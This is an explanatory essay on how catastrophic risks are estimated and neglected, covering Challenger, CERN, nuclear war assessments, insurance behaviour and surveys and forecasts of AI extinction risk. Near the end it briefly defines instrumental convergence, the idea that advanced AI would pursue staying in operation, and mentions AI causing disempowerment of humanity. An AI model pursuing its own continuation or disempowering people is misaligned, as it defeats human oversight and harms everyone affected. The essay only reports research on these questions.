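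The panel spent much of 2026 gathering evidence and views. Cetto said in April that the panel would release its report in 2027, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). Two days later, governments, scientists and campaigners discussed the panel's work at UN headquarters, as Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the assessment as under way. The General Assembly will consider the assessment in 2027.

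| Assessment | What officials included | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| US strategic war plan, as of 2004 | Blast | Fire |
| US estimate for India and Pakistan, 2002 | Deaths from blast | Deaths from mass fire |
| Defense Department assessments | Prompt military effects, including local fallout | Effects on climate and food |
| National Academies, 2025 | Fire, smoke, climate, food and society, without totals | Fallout |
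| UN panel, due 2027 | All of these, under its mandate | Not yet known |

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's estimate of the danger of flying the Space Shuttle was far too low. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and published his own findings as Appendix F of its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

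Better evidence was already available. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that with great care engineers might get a mature rocket's failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. The managers seem to have treated their safety requirement as an estimate of the shuttle's actual safety.

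NASA also misread the evidence from shuttle flights that returned safely. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on some flights hot gas had eroded them. In one case the gas burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three, because the ring could have lost three times as much before failing. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisational and political conditions at NASA obscured safety concerns that people in several teams already had.

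A run of safe flights was in any case weak evidence for the managers' figure:

| Risk of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance that the first 24 flights all survive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

Someone who began by thinking the engineers and the managers equally likely to be right should still have given the engineers a 44% chance after 24 safe flights. The safe flights were therefore almost no help in choosing between the two figures, and the damaged O-rings were a good reason to prefer the higher one. The loss of the 25th flight would have raised the engineers' chance of being right to 99.9%.

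Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. In 2011, near the end of the programme, NASA released a retrospective analysis that put the risk on the early flights at roughly 1 in 10. If that is right, the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000, and NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights safely. But the 1 in 10 figure comes from a model, and those 24 flights are some reason to suspect it is a little high. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

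Kroll and colleagues point out that multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate parts can also produce a falsely low estimate. Suppose each of two seals fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same flight only once in a million flights. But if cold weather stiffens the rubber in both, the chance that both fail could be close to 1 in 1,000. An engineer could know about the effect of cold and still leave it out of the estimate by multiplying the two probabilities.

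They also argue that before disasters of this kind, people knew about the dangers and failed to act. This is partly a selection effect, because investigators study the worries that came before an accident and rarely those that came to nothing. But the record of earlier rockets contradicted the managers' estimate before Challenger flew, so faulting it doesn't require hindsight.

### CERN and the word "zero"

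Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, the machine near Geneva in which the European physics laboratory CERN smashes protons together, might create a tiny black hole or some other exotic object that would destroy the Earth. In 2007, a year before the machine started, Elizabeth Kolbert reported in the *New Yorker* that CERN had told its officials to say the probability was zero rather than very small. Her source was Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, so this is good evidence of the laboratory's policy, though not evidence that physicists there privately thought the danger was real.

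They had strong reasons not to. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. CERN's 2008 safety review calculated that these collisions had already done the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes on the Earth. This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates would probably fly straight through the planet, while something made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed much of the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects. Astronomers can see very old ones that still exist. This evidence also avoids the problem that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

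All this supports a very low probability, but not zero, because some step in the reasoning could be wrong (argument failure). Whether the difference matters depends on the stakes. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means an average of 160 deaths, which an ordinary safety regulator would not ignore. At 1 in a trillion, the average is less than a hundredth of a death.

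### When rounding to zero is defensible

People regularly have to round small risks to zero. Officials can reasonably do this when a risk is too small to change any decision, even after allowing for mistakes in the reasoning behind the estimate. A shuttle manager could not reasonably ignore the risk of losing a shuttle, because the difference between a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance should have affected who flew and whether NASA stopped to redesign the seals.

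Rounding also becomes risky when someone else will use the figure. If an agency rounds ten unrelated hazards of 0.4% each to the nearest whole per cent, its table will show ten zeros, although the chance that at least one happens is nearly 4%. The estimate for India and Pakistan had a similar flaw, because people estimated deaths with a method designed for choosing targets. A note beside the total listing what it leaves out would prevent much of this harm and take almost no effort.

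CERN had a reasonable case for saying the risk was zero. Physicists are reluctant to call anything impossible, and many listeners hear "very small" as an admission that the danger is real. If the true figure is anywhere near as low as the evidence from stars suggests, "zero" misled nobody in a way that mattered. Instructing officials to say it is harder to defend. If they must say "zero" whatever they think, their answer gives the public no information about the risk, since a laboratory hiding a real danger would say the same. They could have said that nobody had found a way for the collider to destroy the Earth, and that similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years. Most people would find that just as reassuring, and a sceptical physicist could check it.

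## Why a known small probability rarely leads to action

Researchers may study a risk, estimate it fairly and publish the figure, and officials may still do nothing. Suppose a report gives a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. That averages a million deaths a year. But an official who serves a four-year term has only a

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%

chance of seeing it happen in office. Someone who ignores the report will get away with it 249 times out of 250, while someone who pays for protection will have to defend the cost at the next election. Ten officials in a row could make the same choice, and over their 40 years the chance of the catastrophe would be about 4%. A hazard that reliably kills 1,000 people a year does a thousandth of the expected harm, but it would cause 4,000 deaths in a single term, and voters would ask about them.

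Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, cites political scientists who argue that voters don't reward politicians for spending money now to prevent a disaster half a century away, so each leader leaves the problem to the next. Companies have similar incentives. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, quotes John Downer's observation that managers hold their posts for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter.

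Inaction also reduces the demand for better estimates, because an agency with no plans to regulate a danger has little reason to calculate what regulation would be worth. Officials can then cite the poor estimates as a reason to keep waiting. Phillips-Robins reported that there were no public regulatory cost-benefit assessments of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorist attacks or regulating misaligned AI. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, describe a cycle in which estimates for rare events are poor, poor estimates make organisations reluctant to invest, and the lack of preparation makes the event worse when it comes.

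### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this kind of neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons". In his 2016 paper of that name, he argues that rare catastrophes need a different explanation from the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a forest or a fishery each take too much and ruin it for everyone. People who overuse a resource can usually see the damage coming. Wiener noted in his 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* that rising prices warn them of scarcity, and that societies have often acted in time. A sudden catastrophe may give no warning.

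Wiener gives three reasons why people rarely act on a small probability of catastrophe. People judge risks by examples they remember, and nobody remembers a catastrophe of this kind, so nothing prompts them to act (the "unavailability heuristic"). Their concern doesn't keep pace with the number of possible victims ("mass numbing"). Penalties also do little to discourage people from creating a risk if the disaster would destroy the institutions that could punish them ("underdeterrence"). Wiener thinks the best argument for acting in advance is that people can't learn from experience with these disasters, rather than that they are uncertain about them. With a common danger, people can try a precaution, see how well it works and adjust it.

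The research on floods supports the first of these. The case for underdeterrence rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. A safety system that removed the whole risk for $100 million a year would save society ten times its cost, but would save the company only a tenth of it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". After human extinction there would be no courts, so even the richest company would escape punishment. Its owners would die too, which should deter them somewhat, but their lives are a tiny part of the harm.

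Trout adds that companies may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, which weakens the incentive further. But Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and thinks other problems, such as competition and overconfidence, matter more in that industry.

Penalties can also fail on a much smaller scale. Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010) note in *The Five Neglects* that when someone merely raises the chance of harm to others, the increase is hard to see and trace. Around St. Louis, for example, towns that build levees push floodwater onto their neighbours, who then build their own. Economists have another explanation for neglect, which *The Psychology of Existential Risk* also mentions. Preventing a catastrophe protects people who didn't pay for it, so everyone has a reason to let others pay.

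### Does concern grow with the number of lives?

Mass numbing could mean that each extra death adds less concern than the one before. If, for illustration, concern equaled the square root of the number of deaths, the certain loss of 1,000 lives would score about 32. A billion deaths would score about 32,000, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of them would also score about 32. People would then be equally concerned about both, although the second means a thousand times as many expected deaths.

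Some psychologists make the stronger claim that total concern can fall as the number of victims rises. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) measured people's emotional responses to appeals for help through self-reports and bodily signs. They found that compassion may begin to decline when a second life is in danger, though describing several people as a unit reversed the effect. *Epidemiology of compassion* cites Butts and colleagues' meta-analysis of 41 studies, which also found a negative effect of larger groups of victims. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

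*Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* reports that fear and anger were more common in news and social media posts that mentioned fewer deaths. This may simply be because people write about a single murder very differently from a year's mortality statistics. It is therefore safer to claim that concern grows too slowly as deaths increase than that it shrinks. Deciding whether to help one child or several is also rather different from deciding how to treat a small chance of a billion deaths.

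In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction is this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve the very highest priority. The Americans' median estimate was 5%, but their median threshold was 30%. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

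Wiener expects experts to be more concerned than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. Coleman and colleagues' results only partly support this. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was 6%, almost the same as the American public's. The two groups seem to disagree about how much a 5% chance of extinction matters.

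In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first gave the probability at which the death of everyone in a city of a million would deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if deaths count equally, even someone who required certainty for the city should accept a threshold of about 0.01% for the world. The comparison evidently helped people notice the difference in scale, but the median threshold remained far above that level.

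It also made no significant difference to how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues. Training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability, made no significant difference either. The training lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and people who had it gave a lower median estimate of the probability of extinction (5%) than those who hadn't (12%).

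Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the everyday issues) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), the control groups averaged 0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 that March. The gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention. The two groups had answered slightly different questions beforehand, so people may not have a settled view. Some may also prefer to help those who are suffering now, which is a moral choice rather than a failure to grasp large numbers.

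### Why people underinsure

People also neglect rare dangers to themselves. According to Trout, behavioural economists widely accept that individuals buy too little insurance against unlikely but very large losses. Managers show similar biases, though older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle such risks better.

One explanation is that people treat a probability below some threshold as zero. They may sort chances into rough categories such as "it may happen" and "it certainly won't", and ignore any risk in the second. Worriers have a lower threshold and buy more insurance. The other explanation is that people misjudge the probability. Some know the average risk but think their own is lower, others underestimate the average itself, and many misjudge the risk because they lack memorable examples.

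Accurate figures should help people who misjudge the risk, but stating the risk over a longer period may work better for those who round it to zero. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Likewise, the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a billion deaths is nearly 7% over a 70-year life. But going uninsured isn't always a mistake, since some people may reasonably expect government help after a disaster.

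Organisations use thresholds as well. Phillips-Robins reports that some American agencies ignore risks below an arbitrary probability, and that the Supreme Court has let agencies round small, uncertain risks down to zero in some circumstances. McMillan and colleagues say that national risk registers often look five years ahead, a period in which the billion-death catastrophe has only a 0.5% chance of happening. They also warn that combining likelihood and impact too simply can make a rare disaster look no worse than a common nuisance. If a register scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, the rarest, most severe event and the most common, least severe event both score five. If the top impact score begins at 1,000 deaths, a billion deaths gets the same impact score as 1,000.

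Rounding to zero doesn't easily explain why the public gives extinction a low priority, because 5% is well above zero. It could still play a part if people don't believe the figure they give. There is reason to suspect they don't, because in one survey the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question changed.

### Growiec and Prettner's paradox

Taking extinction seriously could make people invest less in the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study this through the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year people have to wait for it. Let M be the yearly chance of human extinction and m the yearly chance that an individual dies of something else. Someone who cares only about their own consumption gives their future the value

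U = Σ (1 − M)ᵗ (1 − m)ᵗ u(cₜ),

where u(cₜ) is the satisfaction they get from what they consume in year t. Each extra year of waiting therefore multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m). In a family line or society of constant size, new people replace those who die, so m drops out and the factor is 1 − M. Having children can make up for an individual's death in this sense, but not for extinction.

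If M, the annual probability of extinction, is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. At 1% it keeps about 60%, and at 5% only 8%. So the more likely people think extinction is, the less worthwhile long-term projects look. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people have less incentive to prevent the danger as it grows, which makes it harder to return to safety.

The model assumes that the risk is the same every year, that an individual's chance of dying doesn't depend on age, and that people have no other reason for impatience. People act on what they believe M to be, which may be far from the truth. The conclusion also depends on M staying the same whatever people do. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a measure would lower the risk, but every measure to prevent extinction is meant to do that, so the paradox is less general than the paper's title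 suggests.

Part of it survives, though. If every year is equally good and the risk is constant, humanity can expect 1/M years, counting the present one:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Expected years | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from cutting it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 11 years | 900 years |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 years | 990 years |

When the risk of extinction is high, a small permanent reduction in it achieves very little, because extinction will probably come soon anyway. But a remedy that removes most of the risk is worth slightly more when the risk is higher. Acknowledging the risk therefore weakens the case for prevention only if people think the available remedies would remove little of it.

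The model also explains present neglect poorly. Growiec and Prettner say that governments act as if M were about zero, in which case M can't be making them impatient. The American public's estimate of 5% for the century is about 0.05% a year, while economic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, 100 times as large. The effect would matter only if people came to expect extinction within decades.

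### When it is reasonable to ignore a tiny probability

Wiener's review gives a principled reason not to act on every small risk. As the probability someone is willing to consider approaches zero, the number of catastrophes they can imagine approaches infinity. Analysing them all would cost too much, and some remedies create dangers of their own. Trying to deflect an asteroid, for instance, might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. The estimates are also unreliable. Phillips-Robins wants officials to calculate the expected costs and benefits, but not to rely on the numbers alone when the probability is very low and the potential loss is enormous.

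The argument that there are endless scenarios to consider is strong for hazards with a one-in-a-billion chance per year and weak for those with a 1 in 1,000 chance. If 30 unrelated hazards each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing a billion people, the chance of a century without such a disaster would be only 5%. The last hundred years included none, so there are probably not many long-standing hazards that likely, and officials could examine them all. The chance would also be 5% with 30 million hazards at one in a billion each, so there could still be far too many hazards that unlikely for officials to examine. The last century is weaker evidence about new technologies, which have existed for only part of it.

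Berger and colleagues cite Posner's estimate that the yearly chance of a strike by an asteroid like the one that may have killed the dinosaurs is between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. Posner valued a human life at only $50,000 and counted 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, which makes extinction a loss of $600 trillion. The expected loss is then $6–12 million a year, more than the $3 million or so that NASA's asteroid survey cost. At the $7 million per life that the US government used, counting only the 6 billion people then alive raises the expected loss to $420–840 million a year. A survey can't prevent all of this loss, but the figures justify a modest search even at these odds.

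Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and orbits. For a newly imagined way the world might end, a guess of 1 in 100 million could easily be a thousand times too high or too low, and there might be an equally good story in which the precaution causes the disaster. As a rough guide, officials can reasonably ignore a yearly chance of around 1 in a billion or less if no tested model or past record supports it. That reasoning doesn't justify ignoring a well-supported chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Wiener warns that deciding which risks are "plausible" can bring back the neglect that Posner wanted to correct.

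### When people overreact

People sometimes overestimate rare dangers, as they did in the study of causes of death. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in a million for others. Students offered more to remove the larger risk when the description was unemotional, but about the same for both risks when it was gruesome.

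In the 1970s, toxic chemicals seeped into homes on an old waste site at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. After heavy media coverage, the federal government moved the residents away and spent huge sums cleaning up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues call this an overreaction, since there is no conclusive evidence that the waste caused lasting health problems and the money could have reduced other risks far more. The lack of conclusive evidence doesn't prove that the site was safe, or that officials could have known it was safe when they had to decide.

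People can both neglect dangers and overreact to them because they respond more to how vivid a danger is than to how likely it is. McMillan and colleagues describe societies that prepare too little before a disaster and overreact afterwards. Insurance customers also tend to split into those who ignore a rare loss and those who worry about it. If nine people in ten pay nothing for protection and the tenth pays ten times what it is worth, the average payment equals its worth, although nobody has paid that amount. A frightening description might persuade officials to act on a 1 in 1,000 danger, but it could be almost as persuasive for a 1 in 1 billion danger.

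## Whether existential-risk estimates run too low or too high

An official who ignores a published danger may not be making a mistake if researchers exaggerated it. Critics of existential-risk research think exaggeration is common. People who believe a risk is large are more likely to study it, alarming estimates attract attention and funding, and many surveys use question formats that encourage high answers. Researchers also have reasons to give low estimates. Most of the evidence concerns AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%.

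### Who chooses to study extinction

Suppose 900 of 1,000 scientists put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. If half of the worried scientists study it, and only one in a hundred of the others do, the new field will have 50 members who say 20% and nine who say 0.1%. Its median estimate will be 20%, although nobody has exaggerated and the median scientist says 0.1%. The field's figure would be a poor guide to what scientists in general believe, but it could still be the better estimate, since the worried scientists may be the only ones who looked at the evidence.

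*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that this kind of selection affects most of the groups whose estimates people quote. Many researchers enter AI because they believe it can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear the change will be for the worse. The essay adds that a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause. These suggestions are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure any of these effects.

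*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how much a self-selected group's estimates can differ from other people's. Before the event, held at Harvard, the audience put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Self-selection is probably not the only cause of the gap, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime.

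Some people who work on AI risk suspect the opposite, that their colleagues give lower estimates in public than in private. Scientists who call a danger likely can sound like cranks, so some may call it unlikely but worth attention in order to sound sober. Some may also worry about starting a panic. If many people lowered their public estimates for these reasons, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than signed estimates.

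Survey results are mixed. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This was higher than most public estimates at the time. Another survey, run at about the same time with 75 people from overlapping organisations, found a median of only 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the estimate. Differences between the samples and the questions seem to matter at least as much as anonymity.

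Fear of ridicule doesn't stop everyone. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two researchers who have given very high estimates under their own names. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without a stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. AI researchers report more fear of criticism when they imagine warning of an unlikely disaster, but these two cases don't show how many others are holding back.

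### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison of worried and unworried forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. It brought together superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages from June to October, participants forecast individually, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written reasons.

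The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the better they predicted the others. The method assumes that careful people move towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the true one. If there is little evidence, a participant may do better by guessing what the others are like.

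The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it give these medians for human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

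The rows for AI and nuclear war use estimates from experts in those fields. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave 20%.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also gives the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from engineered pathogens (0.01%), natural pathogens (0.0018%) and causes that don't involve people (0.0043%). Because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers asked about the two kinds of pathogen only in a separate survey afterwards, which left one of the main hazards out of the tournament's debates.

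The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly the same for nuclear war, a much older danger with far more evidence. People who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for the others. Both results suggest that the disagreement comes more from a general readiness to believe in extinction than from what AI experts know about AI.

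Selection may explain part of that readiness. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and count AI among the greatest threats, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody tested this, and the dropouts could have included worried people as well as sceptical ones.

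Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among AI experts, the median for extinction from AI was 3% overall but 0.24% in the top fifth, and among superforecasters it was 0.38% overall and 0.088% in the top fifth. These results give sceptics only limited support, because the top fifth of AI experts was just five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect only familiarity with each other's views.

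### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. The researchers think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant dates, when a wrong forecast wouldn't soon embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

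That pattern also fits an honest belief that the danger is decades away. A sceptic who forecasts almost no risk by 2100 is just as unlikely to be embarrassed soon. The worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were. This is slight evidence that they didn't lower their numbers to fit in, because people who think others share their fears have less reason to hide them.

The format may have contributed. In the online discussion, participants recalled arguing through written comments, often waiting a week or more for a reply, and forgetting their own reasoning by then. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early pandemic forecast.

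In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast and find the sources of such disagreements. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

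The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI will develop gradually, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that AI assistants will protect their users from manipulation. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, replied in effect that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake. Evidence could settle some of this, such as how quickly AI improves. It is harder to see how anyone could establish, before the first serious failure happens, whether it will be recoverable.

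### Were the forecasters right about AI progress?

The tournament's short-term questions offer a partial test. Participants forecast how well AI would do in the Mathematical Olympiad and on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. AI did better than they expected on all four. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters, who had also given lower estimates of extinction risk, were therefore further off.

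It is tempting to conclude that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction is also too low. A questionnaire after the tournament makes it possible to say roughly by how much. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would, arrives by 2070. The median estimates of extinction by 2100 changed as follows:

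| | No assumption | AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The first column differs from the earlier medians because only some participants answered. On these figures, superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate only about fourfold, to half of the experts' estimate without that assumption. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI would do once it existed. People who find they were badly wrong about AI's progress might also change their minds about that, but we can't tell from the questionnaire whether they would.

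Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so the results on AI don't show that the experts are better forecasters in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would do equally well on questions about extinction until an extinction happened.

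One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Percentages and odds

The most damaging evidence against the published numbers came from the institute's survey of the public. College graduates put the chance of extinction at 5% when answering in percentages and at 1 in 15 million when answering in odds. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2% in percentages but 1 in 30 million in odds, which is 600,000 times lower.

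The obvious explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, so they use 2% to mean "hardly any chance". If so, most surveys of extinction risk push answers upwards. But the odds version also showed people ten examples of other probabilities, including the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, and those examples could have pulled the answers down. Testing percentages with the same examples, and odds without them, would separate the two effects.

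In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher Katja Grace doubts that the effect explains experts' answers. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to use a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would write 5. Many AI researchers also give 10% or 50%, and these can't all stand for tiny numbers. Grace is probably right about the high answers but is less convincing about 5%, which many people might use to mean "unlikely". An employee of the institute also guessed that the effect is smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would turn 3% into 0.005%.

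### Surveys of AI researchers

For several years the most quoted figure on AI risk has been a median of 5%, from surveys that Grace leads at AI Impacts. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each answered one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and a further question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other. The medians in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also at least 5%.

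Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who said the AI Impacts survey was biased in both its questions and its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took a "doomer" perspective. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, since the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that senior people who get a lot of email were less likely to reply. Others objected that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

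Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied. If all the others put the risk at zero, just 7 or 8% of those invited would put it at 5% or more. That assumption is absurd, but it shows how much the result depends on who didn't reply.

Grace has good answers to part of this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started answering reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her team found that women, who expected less extreme outcomes, were less likely to reply, but so were people who had studied in Asia, who gave higher estimates of the risk. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5%.

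Respondents who had thought little about the subject are the most likely to be guessing, and so the most exposed to the effect of the percentage format. Those who had thought a lot about it gave similar or slightly higher numbers, but selection is most likely in that group. The agreement between the two groups makes it less likely that either problem alone produced the 5%. However, the format could have inflated the first group's answers and selection the second's.

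Newer surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether the 5% has changed. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. He asked how much they agreed with various statements. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so a respondent who thinks researchers should be concerned may not think the danger is large.

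Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about the arguments for concern. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. He suggests that better communication should start with such concepts. That would help if people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, but they may also not know the arguments because they find the danger implausible and have little reason to read about it. This is harder to settle with Field's sample, because most of the roughly ten safety researchers in it had taken part in a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

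Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much more alarming figures. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They estimated that if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific precautions, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the chance was 21.5%. With practical precautions, the chance was still above 5% for every risk.

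"Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so these results are not estimates of existential risk, or even of global catastrophic risk in the usual sense. They are compatible with the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

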